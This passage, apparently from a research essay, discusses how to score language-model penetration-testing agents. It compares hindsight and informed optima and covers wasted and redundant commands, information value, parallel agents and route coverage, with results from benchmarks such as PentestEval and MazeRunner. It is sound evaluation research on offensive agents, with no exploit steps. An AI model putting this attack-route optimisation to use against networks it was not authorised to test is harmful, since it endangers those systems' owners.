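The risk is greater when a person supplies the optimum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives its ratio a range of 0 to 1 but allows a human expert to determine the shortest solution. That range is guaranteed only if the expert's solution is in fact the shortest. DetourBench avoids this problem by searching every state its tasks can reach, which is possible because the tasks are small and their rules are fully specified. Few realistic networks meet both conditions.

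According to DetourBench, the earlier benchmark CORE instead uses a reference that varies with the agent. It takes the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the agent's own and divides that path's length by the length of the agent's path. On the example network, an agent that took O-W-F-D with 9 commands would score 9/9, although 7 would have been enough. An agent whose path was shorter than every acceptable path would have no score.

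A ratio above 1 can also occur when the graph is correct. If an edge's weight is an average, a lucky agent may need fewer commands, and a tool that combines several commands into one also lowers the count. An evaluator should therefore read the log before changing the graph, and publish the uncapped ratios with the number of runs that exceeded 1.

### What tests of intrusion agents report instead

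No published test of a language-model intrusion agent appears to divide the optimal cost by the agent's cost. Irregular's measure of divergence from an optimal policy may come closest, but no scores for it are public.

Existing tests mostly report effort without a minimum to compare it with. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) reports time, cost in dollars and the number of tool calls. Its agent took a median of 96 seconds on the challenges it solved and 509 seconds on those it did not solve. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, lists the average cost of a successful run as a measure of efficiency. Dos Santos relates the number of useful findings to the number of tokens used.

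Other tests use the word "efficiency" differently. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), exploration efficiency is the number of targets an agent solved divided by the number it explored. An agent that solves two of the four targets it explored scores 0.5 whether it used 20 commands or 200. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to using a reference route, because a language model compares a summary of the agent's run with a solution written by a person. Efficiency is one of six qualities in the resulting score, but the model judges it rather than calculating it from counted costs.

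The nearest precedents involve attackers that learn by trial and error in a simulation. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) compares such an attacker with standard graph-search algorithms on the same attack graph. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates the best possible score. Its three main test networks have 16 machines each, two of which hold sensitive documents worth 10 points apiece. Every scan or attack deducts one point, and an attacker has to break into at least three machines. The maximum is therefore 20 − 3 = 17 points, assuming every attack works.

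On one of these networks, the best run of one learned attacker earned 16 points, or 94% of the maximum. Its route cost 4 points when 3 would have been enough, so its cost ratio was 0.75. The two ratios differ because the 20 points for the documents are large compared with the cost of reaching them. Comparing costs is therefore a better way to measure a route's efficiency than comparing rewards.

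## The best route in hindsight and the best choice on what was known

Path optimality compares an agent's route with the best route for an attacker who knows the full attack graph, so exploration lowers the score even when any attacker in the agent's position would have needed it. To tell how much of the shortfall comes from missing information rather than poor choices, an evaluator also needs to compare the agent's choices with the best ones it could have made given what it knew at the time.

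### Two optima

The hindsight optimum is the cost of the cheapest route for someone who already knows the whole graph. For a network g it is

H(g) = min c(R), over all routes R in g.

The informed optimum is the lowest expected cost that any strategy could achieve from the information the agent had. A strategy π is a rule that chooses the next command from the commands and outputs so far, and C(π, g) is what it spends to reach the goal on network g. Let b be the list of networks that fit what the agent knew at the start, with a probability for each. Then

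I(b) = min E[C(π, g)], over all strategies π, with g drawn from b.

Someone with the map can do at least as well on every network, so the average hindsight optimum is never higher than the informed optimum. An agent's average excess cost therefore has two parts:

E[C(agent, g)] − E[H(g)] = (I(b) − E[H(g)]) + (E[C(agent, g)] − I(b)).

The difference I(b) − E[H(g)] comes from not knowing the network, and no strategy can remove it. The rest of the gap between the agent's route and the best route in hindsight is avoidable. This avoidable part can't be negative on average, although it can be in a single run if the agent gets lucky.

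### Ten hosts and one password

Suppose ten hosts look alike and one of them holds a password that the agent needs. Searching a host counts as one step, and so does using the password. Someone who knows where the password is can search that host and use the password, so the hindsight optimum is two steps.

An agent without that knowledge can do no better than search the hosts one at a time without repeating any. The password is equally likely to turn up on any search from the first to the tenth, so finding it takes 5.5 searches on average. Using the password adds one step, which makes the informed optimum 6.5 steps. If each run is scored by dividing the hindsight optimum of 2 steps by the number of steps taken, even this agent averages only 0.40, the mean of 2/2, 2/3 and so on down to 2/11.

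A second agent searches every host twice before moving on, including the one with the password.

| | Flawless searcher | Agent that searches twice |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 6.5 | 12 |
| Price of not knowing | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Avoidable remainder | 0 | 5.5 |
| Mean ratio to the hindsight optimum | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Informed optimum divided by average cost | 1 | 0.54 |

Both agents look poor on the hindsight ratio, which also depends heavily on how many decoys the builders added. With 100 hosts, the flawless searcher's mean ratio falls to 0.08 even though its method is the same. Its score against the informed optimum stays at 1.

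A weakness of the informed standard is that luck affects the score. If the careless agent starts with the right host by chance, its total is 3, less than half of the informed optimum. The number of searches a flawless agent needs has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so an average over five runs has a standard error of about 1.3, and an average over 100 runs about 0.3. The builders must also move the password between runs. If it stays on the third host, an agent that searches in address order will have a total of 4 every time and appear to beat the optimum.

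### What the agent could see

The agent in the example log entered the example network through W and took a route of 9 commands. A route through M would have taken 7. Whether the choice of W was an error depends on what the agent could see from O.

Suppose the two servers looked the same, and the agent knew that one led to a 7-command route and the other to a 9-command route, but not which was which. Either choice had an expected length of 8 commands, so choosing W was not a mistake. Of the two excess commands, one came from not knowing which server was which (an expected 8 instead of 7), and the other came from bad luck (9 instead of the expected 8).

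Now suppose a scan had shown that breaking into M would take two commands and breaking into W would take three, but had revealed no difference between what lay behind them. M was then the better choice by one command, so the agent made a one-command error by choosing W, even though its route turned out to be two commands longer.

### Travelling without a map

An attacker may also have a map without knowing which steps will work. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, compares this situation with the Canadian Traveller Problem, citing Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991). The traveller knows the roads but learns whether one is blocked only when he reaches it. In Hoffmann's "Canadian Hacker Problem", the attacker instead has to attempt a step to learn whether it is blocked, but he keeps every machine he has taken, so he does not have to retrace his steps after a failure.

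The example network shows how this changes the best choice. Suppose an agent knows all the edges and their weights, but is unsure whether the step from K to D works. Trying it takes two commands either way, and a second try would give the same result. If it works, the route through M takes 7 commands. If it fails, the agent has spent 7 and needs 5 more to go through F, for a total of 12. With a probability p that the step works, the expected cost is

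7p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 5p.

The route O-W-F-D always takes 9 commands, so the route through M is better only if p is above 0.6. At p = 0.5, an agent should go through W. If the step from K to D would have worked, that agent gets a hindsight ratio of 7/9 even though it chose correctly. At p = 0.8, an agent should go through M, but in one case out of five it will spend 12 commands and get a ratio of 9/12, even though that choice was also correct.

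These calculations need probabilities. Computer scientists who study decisions made without full information often avoid needing them by using the competitive ratio, which is a strategy's cost divided by the hindsight optimum, on whichever network it might face makes that result largest. Unlike path optimality, the competitive ratio is better when it is lower. A strategy that searches the ten hosts in a fixed order may find the password last, so its ratio is 11/2 = 5.5. If it picks the order at random, its expected cost is 6.5 wherever the password is, so its ratio is 6.5/2 = 3.25. The fixed-order agent that searches every host twice has a ratio of 21/2 = 10.5.

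Because the competitive ratio measures the worst case, it gives no credit for using good hints. Suppose one host has a name that suggests it holds the password, and the hint is right nine times out of ten. An agent that starts with this host will usually finish in two steps, but in the worst case the hint is wrong and the password is on the last host it searches. Its competitive ratio is therefore 5.5, the same as if it had ignored the name. Much of an attacker's skill lies in reading such hints, so the competitive ratio is a poor way to score intrusion agents.

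### Scans as paid information

Researchers in automated planning usually model an attacker's ignorance as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), the states are network configurations, the actions are scans and attacks, and each action returns an observation that reveals part of the state. The attacker holds a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each observation. The best policy for this model, starting from the agent's initial belief, gives the informed optimum.

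*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) describes a case with one target machine and two possible attacks on different programs. A single protection mechanism, if enabled, blocks both. Success adds 100 to the attacker's score, and each scan or attack subtracts 10. After a scan has shown that the first program is running, the second attack has about a 20% chance of working. Its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10, so it is worth trying. If the first attack has failed, the protection is probably on, and the chance drops to about 5%. The expected value is then −5, and the attacker should give up on this machine. An evaluator who looks only at the machine's true configuration would judge the second attack the same way in both cases, even though it is a good decision before the failure and a bad one after it.

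Scans also add to the total in this model, so the best policy uses them only when the result could change the agent's next step. In the ten-host example, suppose a scan that adds 1 would reveal which half of the hosts contains the password. The agent would then need three searches on average instead of 5.5, for a total of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. An agent that skipped the scan would waste 1.5 on average, even if it never searched a host twice. If the scan added more than 2.5, skipping it would be better.

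### Objections to the informed standard

The informed optimum is hard to compute. Sarraute and colleagues compared their full model with a faster approximation on networks of up to six machines. The approximation lost 2% of the attack's value on average and 14% at worst, and the average loss grew with the number of machines. It took less than 37 seconds on networks with about 100 machines and 100 attacks, but nobody could check its loss at that size. The approximation is designed never to overstate what an attacker can gain, so a very good agent could beat its estimate even if the graph has no errors.

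Even in this model, the attacker knows more than most intrusion agents do. He knows the network layout and the firewall rules, and is unsure only about the software on each machine.

A deeper objection is that somebody has to choose the initial probabilities. Hoffmann considers the question of how to obtain them "still wide open". An evaluator cannot get them from the agent either. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that language models cope with uncertainty by matching patterns in a written description of the target and ignoring parts that no longer apply. Such a description does not list possible networks with a probability for each.

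Language models also bring knowledge from training. Happe and Cito's agent guessed passwords based on the source of its targets' names, and a standard based only on scan results would not account for such guesses. Suppose the builders of the ten-host network put the password on the last host half of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine. An agent that knows this habit starts with the last host and needs 4.5 on average, while one that searches in random order needs 6.5. The difference of 2 is avoidable only if a competent attacker should know the habits of people who build test networks. A model that remembers the solution from its training data needs only 2, but that result is not evidence of how well it searches.

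Evaluators can settle which probabilities to use by generating the test networks at random with a program, because they then know how often each layout occurs. They can publish these frequencies and give them to the agent. Singer and colleagues already generate networks automatically, though for a different purpose. Random generation works best for small networks, where evaluators can still compute the optimum. The agent may still draw on background knowledge about anything the program copies from real systems.

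The definition also assumes the agent continues until it succeeds, but real tests have limits. Hoffmann suggests fixing a budget and maximizing the chance of reaching the goal within it. With a budget of 6 on the ten-host network, a flawless searcher succeeds half the time and the agent that searches twice succeeds 20% of the time. This version includes failed runs without requiring anyone to decide how heavily to penalize a failure.

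### People and programs with the same information

When the informed optimum can't be calculated, an evaluator can compare the agent's cost with the average cost of human testers who are new to the network and have the same address range, tools and rules. No strategy can beat the informed optimum on average, so the testers' average is an upper estimate of it. If testers averaged 8 on the ten-host network, at least 4 of the cost would be avoidable for an agent that took 12. The comparison would miss another 1.5 of avoidable cost, because the testers' average was itself 1.5 above the optimum.

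People are expensive, and each can see a network for the first time only once, but a reference agent can repeat the test as often as necessary. It might be an older model or a simple script that searches hosts in random order without repeats. Anyone can check what information a script has, but it may be a weak reference on a realistic network, where an agent can outperform it and still make many avoidable mistakes.

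### Scoring one decision at a time

An evaluator can also stop the attack at a chosen point, show every agent the same situation and score only the next choice. Earlier errors and lucky finds then play no part. In principle, these scores add up to the avoidable cost. Let Q(x, a) be the expected cost from now on if an agent with information x takes action a and then continues optimally. The loss from that action is

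Q(x, a) − min Q(x, a′), over all available actions a′.

Adding up these losses over each run and averaging across runs gives the avoidable remainder. In the ten-host example, a new search has a loss of 0 and a repeated search has a loss of 1. The agent that searches twice repeats 5.5 searches on average, so its avoidable remainder is 5.5.

Computing Q is as hard as computing the informed optimum, so existing tests use expert opinion instead. For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable web applications and divided an attack into stages, including deciding what to attack next. At this stage, a model is given a profile of the target from standard scanning tools, a list of weaknesses that experts have already narrowed down, and any responses to earlier attacks. It rates how promising each weakness is as the next step, from 0 to 4. Three experts rated the same weaknesses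 independently and agreed almost perfectly.

The score is the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by the overlap between their lists of the highest-rated weaknesses. The overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Full agreement gives a score of 1. The nine models averaged 0.25, from 0.07 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.34 for Qwen-Max.

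| How the ratings were produced | Average score |
|---|---|
| By the models, with standard instructions | 0.25 |
| By published severity scores, without a model | 0.245 |
| By the models, with instructions to reason in steps | 0.31 |
| By the models, after being told the goal of the current step | 0.50 |

The models did no better than a ranking by general severity, which does not depend on how far the attack has progressed. Yang and colleagues found that the models judged each weakness separately, without accounting for which ones had to be exploited first. In graph terms, they favoured edges that started from nodes they had not reached.

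A score of 0.25 does not mean that three quarters of the choices were wrong, because the measure tests whether a model recognises all the best options and an attacker needs only one. In one case, the experts gave their highest rating to three weaknesses, and Qwen-Plus gave its highest rating to just one of those three. An attacker who followed the model would have made a choice the experts endorsed. The score was still only 0.325, despite a rank correlation of 0.976, because the model had left out two equally good alternatives.

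The experts' ratings may also contain some hindsight. Each expert attacked a system until he succeeded, and a panel then reviewed and merged the solutions. The models had to rate the weaknesses without having completed the attack. When Yang and colleagues gave the models the goal of the current step, such as logging in as an administrator, their average score doubled. Some of the original gap between the models and the experts may therefore reflect missing information, though a skilled attacker should be able to work out many of these goals unaided.

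Complete attacks succeeded more often with better decisions. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o through the stages in a fixed order, three times on each application. When given expert answers for finding and filtering weaknesses, it succeeded in 53% of runs. Adding the experts' decisions raised this to 67%, or five more successes in 36 runs. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

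### Decisions with the whole graph in view

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, tested a related ability in defenders. They gave four language models complete attack graphs for seven scenarios, with 6 to 30 nodes and up to 44 routes. They also listed the available security controls, what each cost and which attack steps it would hinder. For each of several budgets, the models had to choose the controls that would minimize the attacker's chance of reaching the target.

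The reference was the set of controls calculated to minimize the attacker's probability of success, given that the attacker takes the route most likely to succeed against whichever controls are in place. A panel of four language models then graded the choices without knowing who had made them.

| Who or what chose the controls | Average grade, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 4.82 |
| Gemini | 4.63 |
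| Grok | 4.56 |
| ChatGPT | 4.51 |
| Claude | 4.29 |
| Rule: cover the most attack steps | 3.91 |
| Rule: take the most effective controls | 3.55 |
| Deliberately poor choice | 1.76 |

The models came close to the optimum on these grades and beat both simple rules. When Malacaria and Zhang calculated the remaining risk directly, the models were near the optimum on smaller graphs but clearly behind it on larger ones.

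The models had the whole graph, but they saw effectiveness and confidence only as high, medium or low, while the optimiser behind the reference used numbers. A control rated medium with high confidence multiplied the attacker's chance of completing a step by 0.4, and one rated high with medium confidence multiplied it by 0.2. Two medium-rated controls on one step therefore reduce the chance more than one high-rated control does (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), but nobody could tell that from the labels. Part of the gap is due to this missing information, but the study does not measure how much.

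The panel's grades are a weaker measure than the calculated risk. Of the four models, Claude made the choices closest to the optimum by calculated risk, but the panel graded them lowest. The correlation between grade and risk weakened from −0.87 on the smallest graph to −0.27 on the largest. Labelling the deliberately poor choice "optimal" raised its average grade from 1.76 to 3.44.

The grades also depended on what the graders knew. When Malacaria and Zhang hid the names of the controls but kept the graph, the order of the grades barely changed. When they removed the graph too, the rule that takes the most effective controls got the highest grade, 5.42, and the calculated optimum fell to 4.31. A judge scoring an intrusion agent's decisions could make similar mistakes if it has too little information or too much. It needs the agent's scan results to tell whether a choice was reasonable, but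 if it also sees the full reference graph, it may mark down a choice that only the graph shows to be wrong.

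## Wasted and redundant exploration

An agent without a map has to explore, so it will inevitably run some commands that bring it no closer to the goal. The agent in the example log used 18 commands, while the lowest-cost route takes 7. Of the 11 extra commands, two came from taking O-W-F-D instead of O-M-K-D, three led to the dead end at B, and six matched no edge. This breakdown doesn't show which of the extra commands the agent could have avoided.

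### Four kinds of extra command

Evaluators often use one word, such as "irrelevant" or "invalid", for four different events. They can test for each event using the log, the reference graph and a record of what the agent controlled at each point.

| What the agent did | Test | Commands in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action whose result it already had | An earlier command did the same thing, and nothing that could affect the result has changed since | 2 (numbers 8–9) |
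| Failed at a valid step | The command attempts an edge that was open to the agent, but the agent gains nothing | 0 |
| Entered a dead end | The command matches an edge that leads to a dead end in the reference graph | 3 (numbers 5–7) |
| Acted on something that lies on no route | The command attempts an attack that has no edge, and a retest confirms that it cannot work | 3 (numbers 10–12) |

The other three extra commands are the first scan and the two that the longer route added.

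Comparing the text of commands is not enough to find repetition, because the same command may return something new later in the attack. One failure also does not establish the result of an attack that works only some of the time. A command can also meet more than one test. If the three attempts on the patched service were identical and could not succeed by chance, the second and third were repetitions, and the example would have four repetitions and one attack that lies on no route. An evaluator can avoid counting a command twice by always testing for repetition first.

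Failures at valid steps are hard to spot because most steps take several commands, and the early ones gain nothing even when the step succeeds. The evaluator can count the commands the agent uses beyond the edge's weight. If the agent had needed six commands to break into the web server instead of three, three would belong in this category.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, a study of a penetration-testing system of that name, show what happens when one count covers everything. Their definition of an invalid command has eight criteria, including repeated scans, tool errors, further attempts after three failures, and departures from the known solution. They compared MazeRunner with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and PentestGPT-V2, a specialised attack agent, on ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. Adding up their counts for the runs with Claude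 Sonnet 4.5 gives these totals:

| System | Commands | Invalid | Share | Machines entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 1,809 | 566 | 31% | 6 |
| Claude Code | 1,736 | 562 | 32% | 2 |
| PentestGPT-V2 | 3,243 | 1,086 | 33% | 2 |

The figures in the last column use a limit of 20 million tokens per machine. The shares of invalid commands are almost equal, so they do not help explain why MazeRunner got into more machines. Counting repeated steps and failed valid steps separately might help, since the systems may differ in how often they made each.

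### Extra commands worth running

If the agent in the example log started with only a range of addresses, it needed the first scan to find W and M, so this command counts as exploration it had to do because it didn't know the network.

Trying the dead end first may also have been a reasonable choice. Suppose the agent at W knew that exactly one of the backup server and the file server led to the database, and that the last step would take four commands from either. Let q be the probability that the backup server was the right one. Trying it first takes 3 + 4 = 7 commands if it is right and 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 if it is wrong, so the expected number of commands is 9 − 2q. Trying the file server first takes 6 or 9 commands, and the expected number is 6 + 3q. The backup server is the better first choice if q is above 0.6. An agent might well think it is, because a backup server often has a connection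 to the databases it copies. At q = 0.8, the expected numbers are 7.4 and 8.4, so the agent would have chosen correctly even though it spent three commands on B without reaching the database.

The first attack on the patched service could also be justified if the scan did not show that the service was patched. The two repeated scans are therefore the only commands in the log that were wasteful however the log is interpreted.

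### Irrelevant commands and wasted ones

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), which includes tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, identifies unnecessary operations by comparing the models' operations with a standard walkthrough. MHBench uses a similar comparison to calculate its shares of irrelevant commands. The method assumes that an agent needs only the commands the solution needs, but whoever wrote the solution already knew the answer. On the network where one of ten hosts holds a password, the method would count an average of 4.5 of the flawless searcher's commands as unnecessary, although each of them ruled out a host.

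A graph that holds only attack steps cannot show this progress. Its nodes record what the attacker controls, so an agent that has ruled out nine hosts is at the same node as one that has just started. Adding nodes for what the agent knows would fix this, but ten hosts, each either searched or not, already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Keeping a separate list of the facts the agent has learned, with the command that revealed each one, is easier.

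Li and colleagues also object that counting completed subtasks ignores attack branches that were wrong but meaningful. They propose a measure called exploration breadth, which they calculate on the graph of the agent's decisions:

breadth = Σ max(outdeg(v) − 1, 0), for all nodes v

Here outdeg(v) is the number of different things the agent tried from v. The agent in the example log tried three things from W (the backup server, the file server and the patched service on the database), so its breadth is 2. An agent that went straight along O-M-K-D would have a breadth of 0. The measure gives exploration some credit, but it counts every branch equally regardless of what the agent learned from it, so the patched service adds as much as the file server.

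### Scoring an action by what it reveals

Information theory offers a more direct measure. If the possible networks have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the agent's uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An action's information gain is the average amount by which it reduces the uncertainty, H. If the password is equally likely to be on any of ten hosts, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

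Not all information is useful, however. The value of an action's information is the amount by which it lowers the informed optimum on average,

I(b) − E[I(b′)],

where b is the agent's belief before the action and b′ is its belief after seeing the result. The action is worth running if this value is at least as high as its own cost. For the ten hosts, with each action costing one command:

| Action | Average information gain, in bits | Average commands saved |
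|---|---|---|
| Scan that shows which half of the hosts has the password | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Search of a new host | 0.47 | 1 |
| Search of a host the agent has already searched | 0 | 0 |
| Scan that identifies every host's operating system | 10 | 0 |

The last row assumes that each host is equally likely to run either of two operating systems, independently of the password. That scan reveals the most about the network but saves no commands. Measuring entropy can therefore identify repetition but may reward collecting information the agent doesn't need, while measuring value in commands identifies both kinds of waste.

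The value measured in commands is as hard to calculate as the informed optimum. Calculating information gain doesn't require finding the best strategy, but it still requires a probability for each possible network. Both measures also assume that the agent takes in everything it reads, which Happe and Cito's agent did not.

A rough substitute is to score the evidence itself. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PentestGPT-V2, which uses such scores to help decide when to attack. A working password or a command session scores 1.0, a confirmed weakness with a published attack 0.8, a program version with known weaknesses 0.5, and a service with no known weakness 0.3. The system averages these scores along a line of attack. In the paper's example, scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 average 0.475.

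This works without a list of possible networks, but it would be a poor measure of exploration. In the example, finding one more service, worth 0.3, would lower the average to 0.44, even though the agent would have learned something. The scale also has no entry for ruling out an attack, which much reconnaissance does.

### Causes of waste in current agents

To find out why agents fail, Deng and colleagues analysed 200 logs of unsuccessful attacks, 40 from each of five earlier systems. Two researchers classified the logs independently and then resolved their disagreements.

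| Main problem | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one line of attack | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| Failing to join completed stages into a chain | 12% |

The problem in the first row is close to failing at a valid step, and forgetting is an obvious cause of repetition. But these figures are shares of runs, so they do not show how many commands each problem wasted. An agent can spend most of a run on one bad approach. On one machine, the original PentestGPT obtained a password hash (a scrambled form of the password), tried and failed to crack it 47 times, and never considered that the login page might have another weakness.

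The evidence that agents forget is fairly strong. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50 penetration-testing instructions, each preceded by varying amounts of old tool output. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the text filled 40% of the context window, then fell to 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. These models are old, and newer ones may handle long histories better.

The program around the model can also discard information the model would have remembered. Peng and colleagues ran 13 attack systems and two simple baselines twice on each of 22 web challenges and reviewed all 660 logs by hand. One system, CHYing, kept only the last ten messages of its history and repeated earlier attempts on the harder challenges. In another, the part that carried out tasks passed the planner too little information about its failures, so the planner assigned nearly the same task again.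 A third system, Tinyctfer, often wrote notes but read them in only two logs. In one of those, the notes misled it into repeatedly trying the wrong kind of attack.

These are the reviewers' explanations of individual logs. Removing a component gives better evidence of cause, and Li and colleagues did this with MazeRunner on five machines. Without its store of tasks and findings, MazeRunner completed 58.8% of subtasks instead of 73.5% and used about 27% more tokens. Without the agent that reviews failures and recommends when to give up on a branch, it completed 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens. The size of these effects is uncertain because Li and colleagues chose machines on which the full system had already done well. If the full system's figures come from the runs used to choose the machines, its results would probably have been somewhat worse on a rerun even with nothing removed.

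An agent that gives up sooner wastes less on hopeless branches but abandons more good ones. PentestGPT-V2 drops a branch when its estimated difficulty stays above a threshold after a minimum number of attempts. Deng and colleagues tried several settings on 30 logs from older machines, including these three:

| Difficulty threshold | Minimum attempts | Good branches dropped | Attempts wasted on hopeless branches | Subtasks completed |
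|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |

The most patient setting wasted more than three times as many attempts as the least patient one, yet completion barely changed. An evaluator who only minimised wasted attempts would choose the least patient setting, which completed the fewest subtasks. Even the middle setting failed on a machine with an undocumented game protocol. The system found the right service, failed three times to attack it, and dropped the branch. Its difficulty estimate could not distinguish a hopeless attack from one that needed a new idea.

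Giving up too early can also result from a mismatch between a model and the program that runs it. One of the systems that Peng and colleagues tested treats any turn without a tool call as the end of the task. With GPT-5.2, this system sometimes stopped after about 20 of its 100 permitted rounds. It scored 55 out of 130 points with GPT-5.2 and 99 with Claude Opus 4.6. Early stopping was one of several reasons for the gap. It would also make GPT-5.2 look efficient on any measure that counts only wasted commands.

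Misleading reference material also causes wasted exploration. Six of the systems could consult a collection of attack notes, and four of them scored higher without it. The largest gain, from 42 to 57 points, came from removing a collection whose sample passwords had kept the agent from trying others. With only two runs per challenge, the smaller gains may be due to chance.

Some exploration looks wasteful because of the weaknesses the machines' builders chose. On one Hack The Box machine, MazeRunner tried a series of common attacks and missed the unusual one that would have worked. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards common methods. But it is sensible to try common attacks first on an ordinary company network, and a builder who wants a hard puzzle has good reason to block them.

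Researchers still disagree about how much Deng and colleagues' remedies help. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT-V2 took full control of 12 of 13 practice machines. Li and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten newer machines and report that it took full control of none. Each group was testing its own system against rivals.

### Several agents at once

Parallel agents can reach the goal sooner while using more commands in total. Suppose two agents on the ten-host network each run one command per minute. Both stop searching as soon as either finds the password, and one of them then uses it.

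| Arrangement | Average minutes | Average commands |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Two agents, each with half of the hosts | 4 | 7 |
| Two agents, each searching in its own random order | 4.85 | 8.7 |
| Two agents, both searching in the same order | 6.5 | 12 |

Dividing the hosts between the agents saves 2.5 minutes and adds half a command on average. Without coordination, the agents still save time but sometimes search the same host. Two copies of one model may well search the hosts in the same order, as in the last row, which nearly doubles the commands without saving any time.

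One of Peng and colleagues' systems, CTFSOLVER, avoids some of this duplication. A first agent explores the target and gives several others different suggestions, and the system can stop the rest when one succeeds. CTFSOLVER scored highest of the 13 systems, although the score does not measure how much work the agents duplicated.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports a non-security software task that took one agent 27.0 minutes and four agents 7.5 minutes. Together, the four agents used at most 30 agent-minutes, 11% more than the single agent. But that task divided neatly into components, and an attacker often cannot begin one step before finishing another.

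*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that direct other agents, measures the benefit of parallel work by dividing the time the work would take in sequence by the time it took. It concludes that the saving depends on avoiding repetition and waiting, not on how many agents run at once. But if the sequential time includes duplicated commands, the ratio can overstate the benefit. In the last row of the table, the ratio would be 12/6.5 = 1.85, although a single agent would have finished just as soon. Comparing the team's time with that of one agent working alone avoids this error.

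Shared notes do not prevent all duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that submitted the same software change two minutes apart. The second had read the shared log only at the start of its session, before the first had submitted anything. It later recorded its result as an independent confirmation. Some duplicates do confirm an earlier result. Repeating an attack that works only half the time can also be useful, because a second agent may succeed where the first failed.

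To score a team of agents, an evaluator can merge their logs by time and count a command as repetition only if its result was already available to the agent that ran it. If two agents break into W at the same time with three commands each, the team has run three more commands than it needed, but none counts as repetition because neither agent had the other's results.

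## Finding one route or finding them all

Extra commands are wasteful only if one successful attack is enough. An attacker who wants the database needs only one route to it, but a network's owner who commissions a test wants to know every route, because closing one leaves the others open.

### The instruction decides the fair score

Seven of the example network's eight edges lie on a route to D. Crossing each of them once takes 17 commands and reveals all three routes. Since the route with the fewest commands takes 7, an agent that did this would get a cost ratio of 7/17 = 0.41. The agent in the example log found only one route and got 7/18 = 0.39.

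If the instruction was to reach the database, 0.41 is a fair score for the thorough agent, because it spent ten commands that the task didn't require. If the instruction was to find every route, the minimum is 17 commands and the same run scores 17/17 = 1. An agent without a map would also have to try the backup server before ruling it out. That would bring its total to 20 commands and its score to 0.85, even though the three extra commands would be reasonable.

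An agent that was told only to get the data should likewise lose no points for missing the other two routes. An instruction such as "test this network" could mean finding one route or all of them, so one agent may stop at its first success while another continues. Evaluators should therefore publish the exact instruction with the scores and tell every agent whether to continue after it reaches the goal.

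### Three ways to count coverage

Route coverage is the share of the reference graph's routes, or of the edges on them, that an agent found. An evaluator can also count only independent routes, which are routes that share no edge:

- coverage by routes = routes found / routes in the graph
- coverage by edges = useful edges crossed / useful edges in the graph
- coverage by independent routes = most independent routes among those found / most independent routes in the graph

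A useful edge is one that lies on at least one route. The example network has three routes and seven useful edges. Only two of the routes, O-M-K-D and O-W-F-D, are independent of each other. The third, O-M-K-F-D, shares edges with both.

| Routes found | By routes | By edges | By independent routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-W-F-D (the example log) | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| O-W-F-D and O-M-K-D | 2/3 | 6/7 | 2/2 |
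| O-M-K-D and O-M-K-F-D | 2/3 | 5/7 | 1/2 |
| All three | 3/3 | 7/7 | 2/2 |

The two middle rows have the same route coverage, but the owner would probably make different repairs after seeing each one. An owner who knew only O-M-K-D and O-M-K-F-D could close the step from O to M and think the database was safe, although the route through the web server would still work.

An agent can also cross every useful edge without completing every route. Suppose it follows O-W-F-D and O-M-K-D, then moves from K to F and stops. It has crossed all seven useful edges but completed only two of the three routes. The third, O-M-K-F-D, follows from these moves because the agent has already shown that F leads to D. An evaluator could credit the third route if the agent points this out in its report.

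### How many edges the owner must close

A blocking set is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route to the goal. If a network has two independent routes, the owner must close at least one edge on each, so every blocking set has at least two edges. The smallest blocking set always has exactly as many edges as there are independent routes, by a theorem that goes back to Karl Menger (1927).

Standard algorithms find both numbers without listing the routes, so they are practical even when the number of routes is very large. The fully connected network with ten hosts has nearly ten million routes but only 11 independent ones, and closing the 11 edges that leave the starting point blocks every route.

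The number alone isn't enough to choose the right edges. After runs through O-W-F-D and O-M-K-D, the owner of the example network has seen the maximum number of independent routes and may decide to close one edge on each. Of the nine ways to do this, seven also block O-M-K-F-D. The other two, closing K to D together with either O to W or W to F, leave it open. To avoid those two, the owner needs to know about the edge from K to F, the only one that neither run crossed.

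Some edges can't be closed. If the company needs the steps from O to M and from M to K for its ordinary work, the only one of the nine pairs it can still close to block every route is K to D and F to D.

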